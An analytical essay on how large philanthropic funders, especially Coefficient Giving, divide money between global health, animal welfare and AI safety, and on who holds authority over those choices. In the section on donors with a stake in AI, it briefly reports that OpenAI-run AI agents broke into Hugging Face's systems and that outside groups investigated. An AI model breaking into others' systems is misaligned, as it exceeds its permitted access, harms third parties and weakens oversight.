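Freedom to choose either option can also leave a donor with worse research than they first chose. Someone who has picked the research might later swap it for a slightly smaller grant for nets, then swap that for a slightly weaker research grant, with each swap looking acceptable. John Broome answers that choosing research over the full grant for nets also meant turning down any smaller one, so the donor should stick with the research or admit to a change of mind. Chang thinks committing to an option can create a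 new reason to stay with it. Either answer gives a funder a reason to set budgets several years ahead.

### The 2016 argument for spreading the money

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained why the organisation divided its money. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty, and they are often hard to separate.

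Karnofsky admitted a case for simply backing the best guess. GiveWell then estimated that nets saved a year of life for about $100, while every cent spent on campaigns to get hens out of cages seemed to do as much good as adding a year of hen life. If a hen counts as much as a human, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as nets. If a hen counts for a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter, they do none. The two causes would be about equally good only if the value of a hen fell within a narrow range, so a funder who wants to do the most good might expect giving based on one worldview to do far more good than giving based on another.

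Open Philanthropy divided its money between causes even without a common scale. Karnofsky thought this made sense for funders who find several worldviews highly plausible and who would get strongly diminishing returns from backing only one. He guessed that in causes such as AI safety, tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities, and that spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good.

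Open Philanthropy gave a worked example in a footnote. A funder has ten equal shares of money and ten worldviews to choose from. A share does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine:

all ten shares to the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units

one share to each worldview: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 units

Spreading the money does 1.4 times as much good as putting it all on the apparent favourite, and the advantage grows if the funder may have misjudged the worldviews. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units a share and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money then does at least 1,008 units of good, while putting it all on the favourite does about 208 on average.

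The example works only if the worldviews are fairly similar in value. If the best one were more than nine times as good as the others, giving it everything would beat an even split. Even in the example, an uneven split does better than an even one. If every tenfold increase in spending doubles the good done, the funder should give about 53% to the best worldview and 5% to each of the others, which yields 15.7 units. For a donor who counts 100 trillion future people, the same rule would leave almost nothing for global health. If safety work does 2,500 times as much good as nets at equal spending, nets should get about $14,000 of a $1 billion budget.

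This case for spreading the money depends on diminishing returns. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* argues that without them, someone who maximises expected value should fund only the cause that looks best on average, however unsure they are.

The footnote can't show that a funder can do without a common scale, because it uses one. To call one worldview five times as good as another, the funder has to measure both in the same units. Karnofsky recognised that worldviews with different moral values might share no units, and offered another argument that doesn't depend on them.

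Suppose people who care about different things, such as animals, the global poor and future generations, have to agree on how to use their money from behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the rest will put some money into everybody's causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. Under the ten-for-two rule, the rich person could give away nine-tenths of the money and still achieve half as much for their own cause, while the others would gain a great deal. Each person judges the deal by their own standard, so nobody has to decide how many hens are worth one child.

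Nobody has made this agreement, and it isn't clear who should take part in it. Someone convinced that AI will probably kill everyone might refuse to give up half their chance of preventing it. Each share would also be much smaller if the agreement included fifty worldviews instead of four.

### Coefficient Giving's present view

According to its newsletter, written by Jeremy Klemin, Coefficient Giving published a new explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, around the time it changed its name in November 2025. *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews. One prioritises measurable gains in wellbeing, often among the world's poorest people, and another prioritises preventing global catastrophes. A third emphasises scientific and technological progress, and the fourth emphasises animal welfare.

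Karnofsky had treated incommensurability as a possible complication, but it is now the funder's main argument. Coefficient Giving rejects any "common currency", such as the value of saving a life today, because people with different worldviews can disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. For example, some people may think that someone who weighs animal and human suffering equally misses what is especially bad about human suffering.

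Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard. It calls this position controversial and doesn't claim it is obviously correct. It adds that diminishing returns could justify diversification even if a common scale existed. It thinks focusing on a single area can make sense for smaller donors, or for people more convinced of one worldview.

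The argument is strongest for animals and the far future. Bed nets and AI safety both aim to prevent human deaths, so a funder could agree with Coefficient Giving about moral values and still compare the two by lives saved in this generation, without putting future generations on the same scale.

A funder that divides money between worldviews by how credible it finds them also needs numbers, or at least a sense of proportion. These reflect its confidence in each worldview, not how many bed nets are worth as much as one AI safety grant.

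### The 2018 plan and the current split

In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard, because it expected that measuring every grant in the same terms would put nearly all the money behind one worldview. At least 50% would probably go to improving the long-term future, mostly by reducing catastrophic risks. About 10% would go to straightforward charity, which then meant GiveWell's recommendations. Scientific research and policy would each get at least $50 million a year. Open Philanthropy had not decided how to divide the rest, and it warned that the whole plan could change. It later announced plans for a "worldview investigations" team to examine the debatable views behind such choices.

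Coefficient Giving says it still has no precise formula for dividing money between causes, and outsiders can't easily reconstruct the split. One comment in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the funder now shows only selected grants on its individual funds' pages. But it has published some totals. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the 2025 figure for health and animals comes from *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

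| Area | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | More than $150 million by September |
| Global health and farm animals | More than $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

The table's totals for 2025 add up to a little over $800 million, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion, so the table omits some giving. On these figures, catastrophic risks received about as much in 2025 as people and farm animals did.

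The 2018 plan implied at least five dollars for the long-term future for every dollar of straightforward charity. In 2026 GiveWell's recommendations and AI safety will each get about $1 billion. The plan covered all the money the funder would ever give, so one year of roughly equal funding doesn't show that the funder has abandoned those proportions. AI safety also now gets far more than the tens of millions of dollars a year beyond which Karnofsky expected returns to fall off. The field has grown since then, so that threshold has presumably risen.

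### Other ways to settle the split

A funder could give each moral theory a probability and then fund whatever has the highest expected value across all of them. This requires comparing what is at stake under different theories, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. Open Philanthropy illustrated this in 2018 with the example of chickens and humans, and it also applies to AI safety.

Suppose a donor is evenly split between a theory on which only people now alive count and one on which 100 trillion future people count too. For $20 billion, the donor can either lower the risk of extinction by one basis point or save 4 million lives with malaria nets. Lowering the risk is worth 800,000 lives on the first theory and 10 billion on the second.

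If the unit is a life saved today, the basis point is worth about 5 billion lives on average, and safety work is 1,250 times as valuable as nets. If the unit is the basis point, a life is worth 1/800,000 of a basis point on the first theory and almost nothing on the second, which averages to about 1/1,600,000. At that average, 4 million lives are worth 2.5 basis points, and nets are 2.5 times as valuable as safety work.

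Both calculations use the same facts and probabilities. Open Philanthropy knew of no clear principle for choosing between them, but it found it more natural to keep the value of a human life fixed, since people who count more beings seem to see more at stake in the world.

A moral parliament avoids this conversion. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the funder thinks it is to be true, and the delegates debate and vote. The outcome depends on the voting rule. If 40% of the delegates favor global health, 35% favor reducing catastrophic risks and 25% favor helping animals, any two groups can outvote the third under majority rule and leave its cause with nothing.

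The split also depends on how the funder counts worldviews. Open Philanthropy started in 2018 with four, defined by whether the far future counts and whether animals do. It then treated the two that count the far future as nearly the same, because both led to similar grants. In a parliament with equal seats for each worldview, merging those two would cut the far future's share of seats from a half to a third.

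Another method is to give each worldview a budget and ask what deals its supporters would make. Suppose that supporters of global health and of catastrophic risk reduction have $10 million each, and both rate a pandemic preparedness project 60% as good per dollar as their favourite project. If they fund it together and returns don't diminish, each side gets $20 million of work that it values as much as $12 million spent on its favourite. Each side does 20% better than it would by funding its favourite alone, and neither has to know how the other measures good.

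Deals over time are harder to enforce. People worried about AI might ask to borrow the health budget now and repay it later, because they think the next few years are decisive. But if AI goes badly, there may be nobody left to repay the loan, and if it goes well, the world may be so rich that health grants do much less good. A funder that runs both budgets could also cancel the debt whenever a new emergency came up. And when several deals would benefit both sides, someone still has to choose between them.

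### The exchange rate in the budget

One objection is that a funder who divides money without a common scale still uses one implicitly, because an observer can try to calculate an exchange rate from the result, whatever method the funder used. At its current bar, Coefficient Giving will pay up to about $5,100 to prevent a young child's death. Suppose its weakest AI safety grants reduce risk by one basis point for $1 billion, or $1,250 per expected life. By stopping there in both causes, the funder acts as if saving one child from malaria were as valuable as saving about four expected lives through AI safety. If it thought the true rate was less than four to one, it could do more good by moving money to AI safety.

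*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) adds that separate budgets can imply inconsistent exchange rates between causes, which wastes money by the funder's own standards. Suppose $1 million spent on nets saves 200 lives in any year. Spent on AI safety, it lowers the risk of extinction by four in 100 million this year but only two in 100 million next year, because the best projects are urgent. A funder with fixed budgets could do better by moving $1 million from nets to safety this year and $1.5 million back next year. The first transfer would save 200 fewer lives and lower extinction risk by a further four in 100 million. The second would save 300 more lives and give up three in 100 million of risk reduction. Together, they would save 100 more lives and lower extinction risk by one in 100 million more than the fixed budgets would.

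Sempere proposes that the funder trade between buckets. The objection doesn't depend on a common scale, since saving more lives and reducing more risk is better on either worldview. But once the funder has made every trade that achieves both, the relative price of lives and safety is the same in both years, and its spending looks like that of someone who chose an exchange rate at the start. Sempere concedes having little insight into how Open Philanthropy works and thinks its real scheme is probably more sophisticated than the simple version.

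A defender can accept this and still deny that the funder used the rate to decide how to divide the money. A book may cost as much as six loaves of bread without any shopper believing that it is as valuable as six loaves. Similarly, a funder can divide its money by credibility or by agreement, and the rate then follows from the size of its budgets and the grants available.

Coefficient Giving's decision to halve its health bar in July 2026 illustrates the reply. The funder expected to have more money, so it doubled what it would pay to prevent a child's death, from about $2,550 to $5,100. If its AI safety grants had stayed the same, the implied rate would have risen from about two expected lives per child to about four, without anyone having to change their mind about the value of children or of AI safety.

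The reply is weaker if the funder also uses such rates to set budgets. In the 2025 letter, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving had tried to equalise the value of the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas". A funder can't do that across worldviews without comparing them in some common terms, however rough, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no shared scale.

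A funder's spending implies a rate of exchange between causes, even if the funder never uses that rate. If the spending implied that saving one child was worth as much as saving 1,000 expected lives through AI safety, the funder would have good reason to reconsider its budgets. Chang's idea of parity suggests how it could do so without settling on an exact rate. It might find rates of two and four equally defensible and still reject 1,000.

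## Who gains and who loses authority over funding when causes are ranked by number?

Ranking causes by number gives more authority to the people who estimate what each cause achieves, usually generalists at a funder or a charity evaluator. A funder needs such estimates to check the exchange rate between causes that its budgets imply. Specialists and charities lose some authority because they have to show results in units that other people chose. Wealthy donors still decide how much to give and whose estimates to trust. The people donors want to help have had little say, whether or not causes were ranked by number.

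### Generalists and specialists

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compare three fields that effective altruists have funded: tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from animal cells) and AI safety. They pooled 177 interviews from their earlier, separate studies of these fields and added 40 more. They use the term "philanthropic metric work" for building and maintaining the tools used to compare, classify and rank charities. The term draws attention to the people who make, argue about and revise the measures.

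In the early 2000s, health campaigners began to call diseases such as leprosy and schistosomiasis "neglected" to attract donors and to set them apart from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which were better known and better funded. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, studied medical research for Giving What We Can. Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics, and had never worked on tropical diseases. Dalton counted HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as neglected too, because the aim was to find out what an additional dollar would achieve, and these three were still underfunded compared with other diseases.

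Dalton's question was sensible for a donor to ask, and the specialists' label was partly a way to raise money. The World Health Organization kept its own list, so the specialists lost control only over money allocated under the new definition.

That money could still matter a great deal to a charity. The parasitologist Alan Fenwick founded the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative in 2002. After GiveWell and Giving What We Can named it a top charity in 2011, it received donations that Fenwick hadn't expected. The next year Giving What We Can lowered its estimate for deworming because reviewers had found errors in the published figures behind it. GiveWell removed the charity from its top list in 2022. Fenwick went to effective altruist events to promote the work, but effective altruists mostly wanted to pay for more of the existing treatments and rarely joined specialists like him in developing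 anything new.

The generalists had much less to measure in cultured meat. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, recommended two nonprofits that promote the technology, although it called its own cost-effectiveness calculation for one of them "too speculative". The other nonprofit predicted that cultured meat could compete with ordinary meat in about a decade, but the evaluator thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. Some scientists and entrepreneurs in the field welcomed the money but resented the people who came with it. One complained about outsiders making "some little, tiny equation that supposedly justifies how good their spending is."

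Many effective altruists had similar doubts. One told the interviewers that very large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers", and another said that the main advocates for each cause were all self-taught.

The interviews are good evidence of how people in these fields saw one another, but they can't show whether the generalists ranked causes worse than specialists would have. The specialists also had their own projects to defend.

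### How AI safety became a priority

AI safety gained its place among funded causes much more through judgement than calculation. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group then known by another name. He agreed with the group that AI with the wrong aims could threaten humanity's existence. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked at what better-informed people were doing, and few of them explicitly endorsed the group's mission or its ability to carry it out. He also thought if its staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into impressive achievements.

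Taillandier and colleagues report that by 2015 Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about both MIRI and the cause. Its staff had carried out what they called a "shallow investigation" by talking informally with researchers and investors who had publicly warned about catastrophic risks. Karnofsky later credited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with changing his view. He had come to think that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

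In 2011, the lack of outside endorsement counted against MIRI. A few years later, Karnofsky no longer thought there was a body of experts whose endorsement MIRI needed. A colleague had concluded that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from past progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI. The case for funding the work rested mainly on the stakes, and less on evidence that more money would reduce the risk.

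People who have already raised an alarm are likely to give an alarming answer when asked. But waiting for an established field of experts might have taken Open Philanthropy many years, since grants like its own helped to create one. AI has advanced very quickly since then. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, was sceptical of the early bets at first, but says in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that they "look quite prescient." The speed of progress is good evidence that Karnofsky was right to take the subject seriously, but much weaker evidence that the grants made a disaster less likely.

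The grants also changed who counts as an expert. A computer science professor told the interviewers that switching to AI safety would have meant losing research funding and supporting fewer students. Philanthropic money let other people make the switch, and some of them now answer the surveys that analysts use to estimate AI risk. The survey results may partly reflect which researchers the funders chose to support.

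Some people in the movement did not welcome the change. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the rest of the community and leaders who had become more interested in existential risk. Another interviewee said that counting future people had made malaria and deworming look like weaker options. A donor who trusted the rankings because of their evidence on malaria might not have expected this.

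### Who answers to whom

Donors themselves once faced demands for evaluation. Horvath (2024), in *Philanthropy by the Numbers*, describes how Congress put strict limits on American foundations in 1969, when many people suspected them of being tax dodges run by and for the rich. In the early 1970s Orville Brim of the Russell Sage Foundation argued that the public was right to wonder what it got for the tax breaks, since foundations rarely checked what their grants achieved. Some people briefly hoped evaluation would make foundations answer to the public.

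By the 1990s, funders mostly used evaluation to make grantees answer to them. Richard Fuld, who ran the investment bank Lehman Brothers, summed up the attitude with "It's my money."

In the late 1990s the Roberts Enterprise Development Fund in California created a measure called social return on investment, which let it compare any two charities, whatever they did. In one calculation, a charity that found work for a recovering addict saved $12,277 in public assistance and produced $1,880 in tax revenue. Both amounts are gains to the government, and neither includes what the job was worth to the person who got it.

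By 2008, half of all foundations, and 84% of those with more than $400 million, regularly and formally evaluated their grantees. The Rockefeller Foundation wanted measurable results within three to five years. Horvath argues that work whose results are harder to prove, such as political advocacy and community building, lost out on funding.

Horvath probably overstates the change, because foundations had never answered to the public very much. But the history helps explain why AI safety gets a great deal of money from funders who expect much firmer evidence from health charities. AI safety would fail the Rockefeller Foundation's test, since nobody can measure within five years whether a grant has made extinction less likely. Funders judge health charities with a model that the charities can read and dispute, but an AI safety group has to convince a grantmaker.

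### Do the numbers move money?

Evaluators would have less power than their critics fear if donors used numbers only to justify what they already wanted to do. Experiments suggest that individual donors partly do this. Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, asked 401 people to imagine either giving $250 to charity or investing it. Participants saw 18 options, scored between 70 and 100 by a website that the researchers described as extremely accurate. About 32% of those giving to charity picked the option with the highest score, compared with 50% of the investors. Someone choosing at random would have picked it less than 6% of the time, so the scores influenced donors, but many preferred a cause they cared about.

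In another experiment, people relied on scores more when they imagined being responsible for an organisation's money. The 419 participants chose between funding research on arthritis, heart disease and cancer, and some saw scores of 92, 86 and 74. Those who imagined being the president of a medical centre were more likely to follow the scores than those who imagined being private donors. Without scores, the two groups made similar choices.

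Scores also had more influence when the options served similar causes. They may therefore help a donor choose between two malaria charities but be less helpful in choosing between malaria and AI safety. Most of the choices studied were hypothetical, and the scores didn't show how many people each option would help, so donors might respond differently to a figure such as $5,000 per life saved.

A professional funder's position is closer to that of the medical centre's president. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It said it wanted to spend faster mainly because it expected much more money to be available later, from Good Ventures, its main donor, and from others. Its second reason was rapid progress in AI, and its third was that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster.

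Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell in a separate decision, mainly to bring the two organisations' funding bars closer together. It compared the bars using a conversion between their units that it had revised seven months before. It also liked being able to give away a large sum with little extra administration, and thought GiveWell could learn from its results more easily than people in many other areas Coefficient Giving funds.

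Coefficient Giving therefore used the scores to help decide where the money went, and expectations about future wealth to set the total. A published explanation can't prove that the funder decided this way. But it gave a large sum to another organisation's researchers when it could have given more to its own programs, which suggests that the comparison influenced its decision.

A large donor's plans can change quickly. In July, Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge, but it has since promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028.

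### How few people hold the money

Coefficient Giving is on track to give away about $2 billion this year, Smith reports, and most of what it has given so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Other donors are becoming more important. Coefficient Giving says they provided more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total.

GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone has committed to GiveWell for this year. That support could shrink quickly, because Coefficient Giving adjusts it more than its other giving when its funding bar moves. In the forum discussion *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a GiveWell employee, speaking personally, wrote that "we don't know yet how GiveWell will behave at large funding levels."

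Growth has been even faster in AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to the field in 2024. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute. Approving grants this quickly makes sense if AI is likely to become far more powerful within a few years, but it leaves fewer people able to object to them.

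Anthropic's employees and founders may soon have far more to give. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports what the company and its people have pledged, and the table converts those amounts at the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | What is still undecided or undisclosed |
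|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | When it will pay out, and details of its governance |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | About $66 billion | Individual employees | How quickly the money will reach charities |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | The co-founders | Timing, amounts and recipients |

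Together these come to about $250 billion, more than 100 times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year. Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges. Each $10 change in the share price moves the total by about $30 billion. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs.

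Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the expected funding is uncertain because it depends on what the assets are worth, what share of them goes to charity soon, and how much of that goes to health and wellbeing. If each of these is half or double what the funder expects, the total could be anywhere from an eighth of the expected amount to eight times as much.

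These donors won't all want the same things. According to Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, and wild animals may benefit. But KQED reports that at least one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to a savings program for American children. People also disagree about whether the money will help the charities, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that it could flood nonprofits close to effective altruism with cash.

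Other taxpayers bear part of the cost. As UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains, a founder who gives away shares can deduct the shares' full market value and also avoids tax on the gain. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue. Brim's question about what the public gets in return also applies to these gifts, but it is hard to answer until the founders have chosen recipients.

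### Donors with a stake in AI

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, a spokesperson said, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they haven't named, so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Similarly, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it planned to pass its own AI shares on to the Against Malaria Foundation. These steps remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the price of AI shares still affects how much donors can give.

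This matters most for groups that examine AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and its staff have since recommended more than $70 million for the group over two years.

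TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI companies will shrink just as the case for checking them gets stronger. That depends on why the shares fall. If investors decide that AI is less capable than they had thought, the danger may be smaller too. If the shares fall because of a serious accident, safety groups could lose funding when they most need it.

Critics might also suspect a group of going easy on the company whose shares fund it, or of being too hard on that company's rival. Nobody would have to order this bias, since researchers know where their next grant is likely to come from. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as the companies' leaders. He also argues that companies shouldn't regulate themselves and that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Philanthropy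 may be the best available source of money, but these groups would be more independent if they could also turn to donors who own no AI shares.

### One dominant buyer

When one funder pays for much of a field, researchers have a strong reason to propose whatever that funder wants. A group that the main funder rejects may have no other source of funding. This pressure is a form of reactivity, the same kind that made law schools change their admissions to suit a magazine's ranking.

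The funder also helps to design the work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post from inside Coefficient Giving, says that the funder's grantmakers often reshape the proposals they receive and create new organisations where they see a gap. Grantmakers are also scarce, and hiring one fewer usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A few people's views about which problems matter can therefore affect an entire field.

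In his 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving's Berger warned against the funder who thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He pointed out that a funding bar helps prevent this, because the funder should support any project that clears it, whatever the funder thinks of the strategy. This is a good argument for numbers, but a bar offers less protection in AI safety, where staff sort grants into tiers by judgement. Applicants can't show that a project clears the bar unless it is expressed in units they can calculate.

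In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it wanted global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly to reduce the risk of groupthink. It offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million to people who would start or expand funds for neglected problems, and it hopes other donors will support them. But Coefficient Giving will choose which of these funds to back first, so they will initially reflect its judgement. A commenter on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* suggested also supporting other evaluators, such as the Happier Lives Institute.

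Outsiders can see only part of what Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, does. It publishes yearly totals and long explanations of its major decisions, and it lists the GiveWell grants it pays for but only some of its other grants. The list also doesn't show which proposals it rejected, and it expects to turn down many good ones.

Its size has advantages too. When it began funding AI safety, very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously, so without one large funder the field might have had hardly any funding. Berger expects many other organisations to grow and doesn't think his own will be overwhelmingly dominant.

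### The case for publishing numbers

Without rankings, money might go to whatever donors felt close to, rather than where doctors in Kinshasa or parasitologists in London thought best. In another experiment, Berman and colleagues told 404 people about Mary, who could give to one of two charities. One would feed five children in Africa for a month for every $100, and the other would give a local homeless person two hours of job training. When participants read that Mary felt attached to her own community, they tended to say she should fund the training, even though they thought the food would do more good.

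The sick and the poor in distant countries can rarely win that kind of attachment, so they have much to gain from donors who rank causes by number. Coefficient Giving, a foundation in California, estimates that its support for GiveWell's recommendations over the past decade has saved more than 100,000 lives. In 2026 it funded two programs for children whose parents had no influence over it. One sent vaccination teams in the DRC to children who had received few or no routine vaccines. The other provided an antibiotic for infants in Burkina Faso, after a large trial found that giving the drug across whole communities cut child deaths by about 14%.

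Berger defends this giving by arguing that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but no market and no majority of voters behind them. That is a good reason for Americans to fund vaccines abroad, but a less convincing one for grants that help shape AI policy, because the results affect the voters themselves.

Horvath also accepts that measurement limits the role of whim in donors' decisions, and that its supporters hoped it would make funding depend less on whom an applicant knows. Bad numbers can be corrected, too. Outside reviewers found the mistakes in the deworming figures, and a new study led GiveWell to raise its estimate for cash transfers. A charity has much less chance of correcting a donor's private impression. Taillandier and colleagues add that these tools let people on ordinary incomes assess charities for themselves, so some of the authority taken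 from specialists goes to small donors.

Publishing an estimate of AI risk limits a funder's discretion much less than publishing a global health estimate, because readers can challenge the reasoning behind the AI estimate but have no surveys to check the number against.

### Who sets the weights

GiveWell's moral weights draw partly on the survey of poor people in Ghana and Kenya, so Horvath's claim that beneficiaries of measured philanthropy "have no relevant say" is too strong in its case. But researchers wrote the questions, and GiveWell decided how much the answers should count. It now uses the weights for grants in the DRC and Nigeria, where no one was surveyed.

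Cash transfers give recipients more control because they choose what to buy. GiveDirectly, which makes these transfers, is preparing for much larger donations, and KQED reports that it has secured investment to supply many more of the mobile phones people need to receive the money. But its program is still below GiveWell's funding bar when judged by weights that recipients only partly set.

Coefficient Giving's fund for countries that are losing health aid gives more authority to officials, though not necessarily to their patients.

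In the comparison with AI safety, poor people have even less say. AI researchers, forecasters and people who work on AI safety estimate the probability of disaster, and the funder's staff judge how much a grant would reduce it. A mother in Kinshasa has as much to lose from extinction as any of them. She may not know how likely it is, but she could say how much protection from that risk she would give up to protect her children from malaria now. IDinsight has surveyed people on how they would choose between cash and saving lives, and a similar survey could offer a choice between an immediate benefit and a lower risk of a later disaster. People who haven't been born yet can outweigh everyone alive in the calculation, but nobody can survey them, so analysts and donors decide how much they count.
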